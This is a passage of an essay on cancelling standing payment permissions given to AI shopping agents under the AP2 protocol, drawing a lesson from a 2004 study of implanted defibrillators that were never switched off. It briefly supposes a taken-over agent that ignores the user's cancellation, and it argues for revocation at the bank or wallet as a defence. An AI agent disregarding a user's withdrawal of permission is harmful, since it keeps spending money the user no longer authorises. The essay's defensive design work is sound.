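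AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. That works for buying trainers within an hour but not for a monthly order that runs for a year. The protocol doesn't define a message for cancelling a mandate with the shops and wallets that accept it. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates and notify the user about them, even though it also treats the agent as a potential attacker. If an attacker has taken over the agent, pressing "cancel" in its app might do nothing.

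The wearer should therefore be able to cancel permission with the bank or wallet, which can refuse the next payment whatever the agent does. EMVCo's shared record of each permission's status might eventually carry cancellations to every company involved. The withdrawal also needs to reach the agent, and any other agent to which it has passed part of the task, so that each can leave its work in a safe state.

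Perhaps withdrawal most often fails because nobody thinks of it. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published interviews with relatives of 100 people who had died with an implanted defibrillator. Relatives in only 27 cases recalled a doctor discussing whether to switch it off. Eight patients received shocks in the minutes before they died. The devices were doing what the patients had agreed to years earlier, when their situation was different. An agent with a standing permission should remind the wearer of it periodically and ask again when circumstances change, such as when the builder stops turning up.
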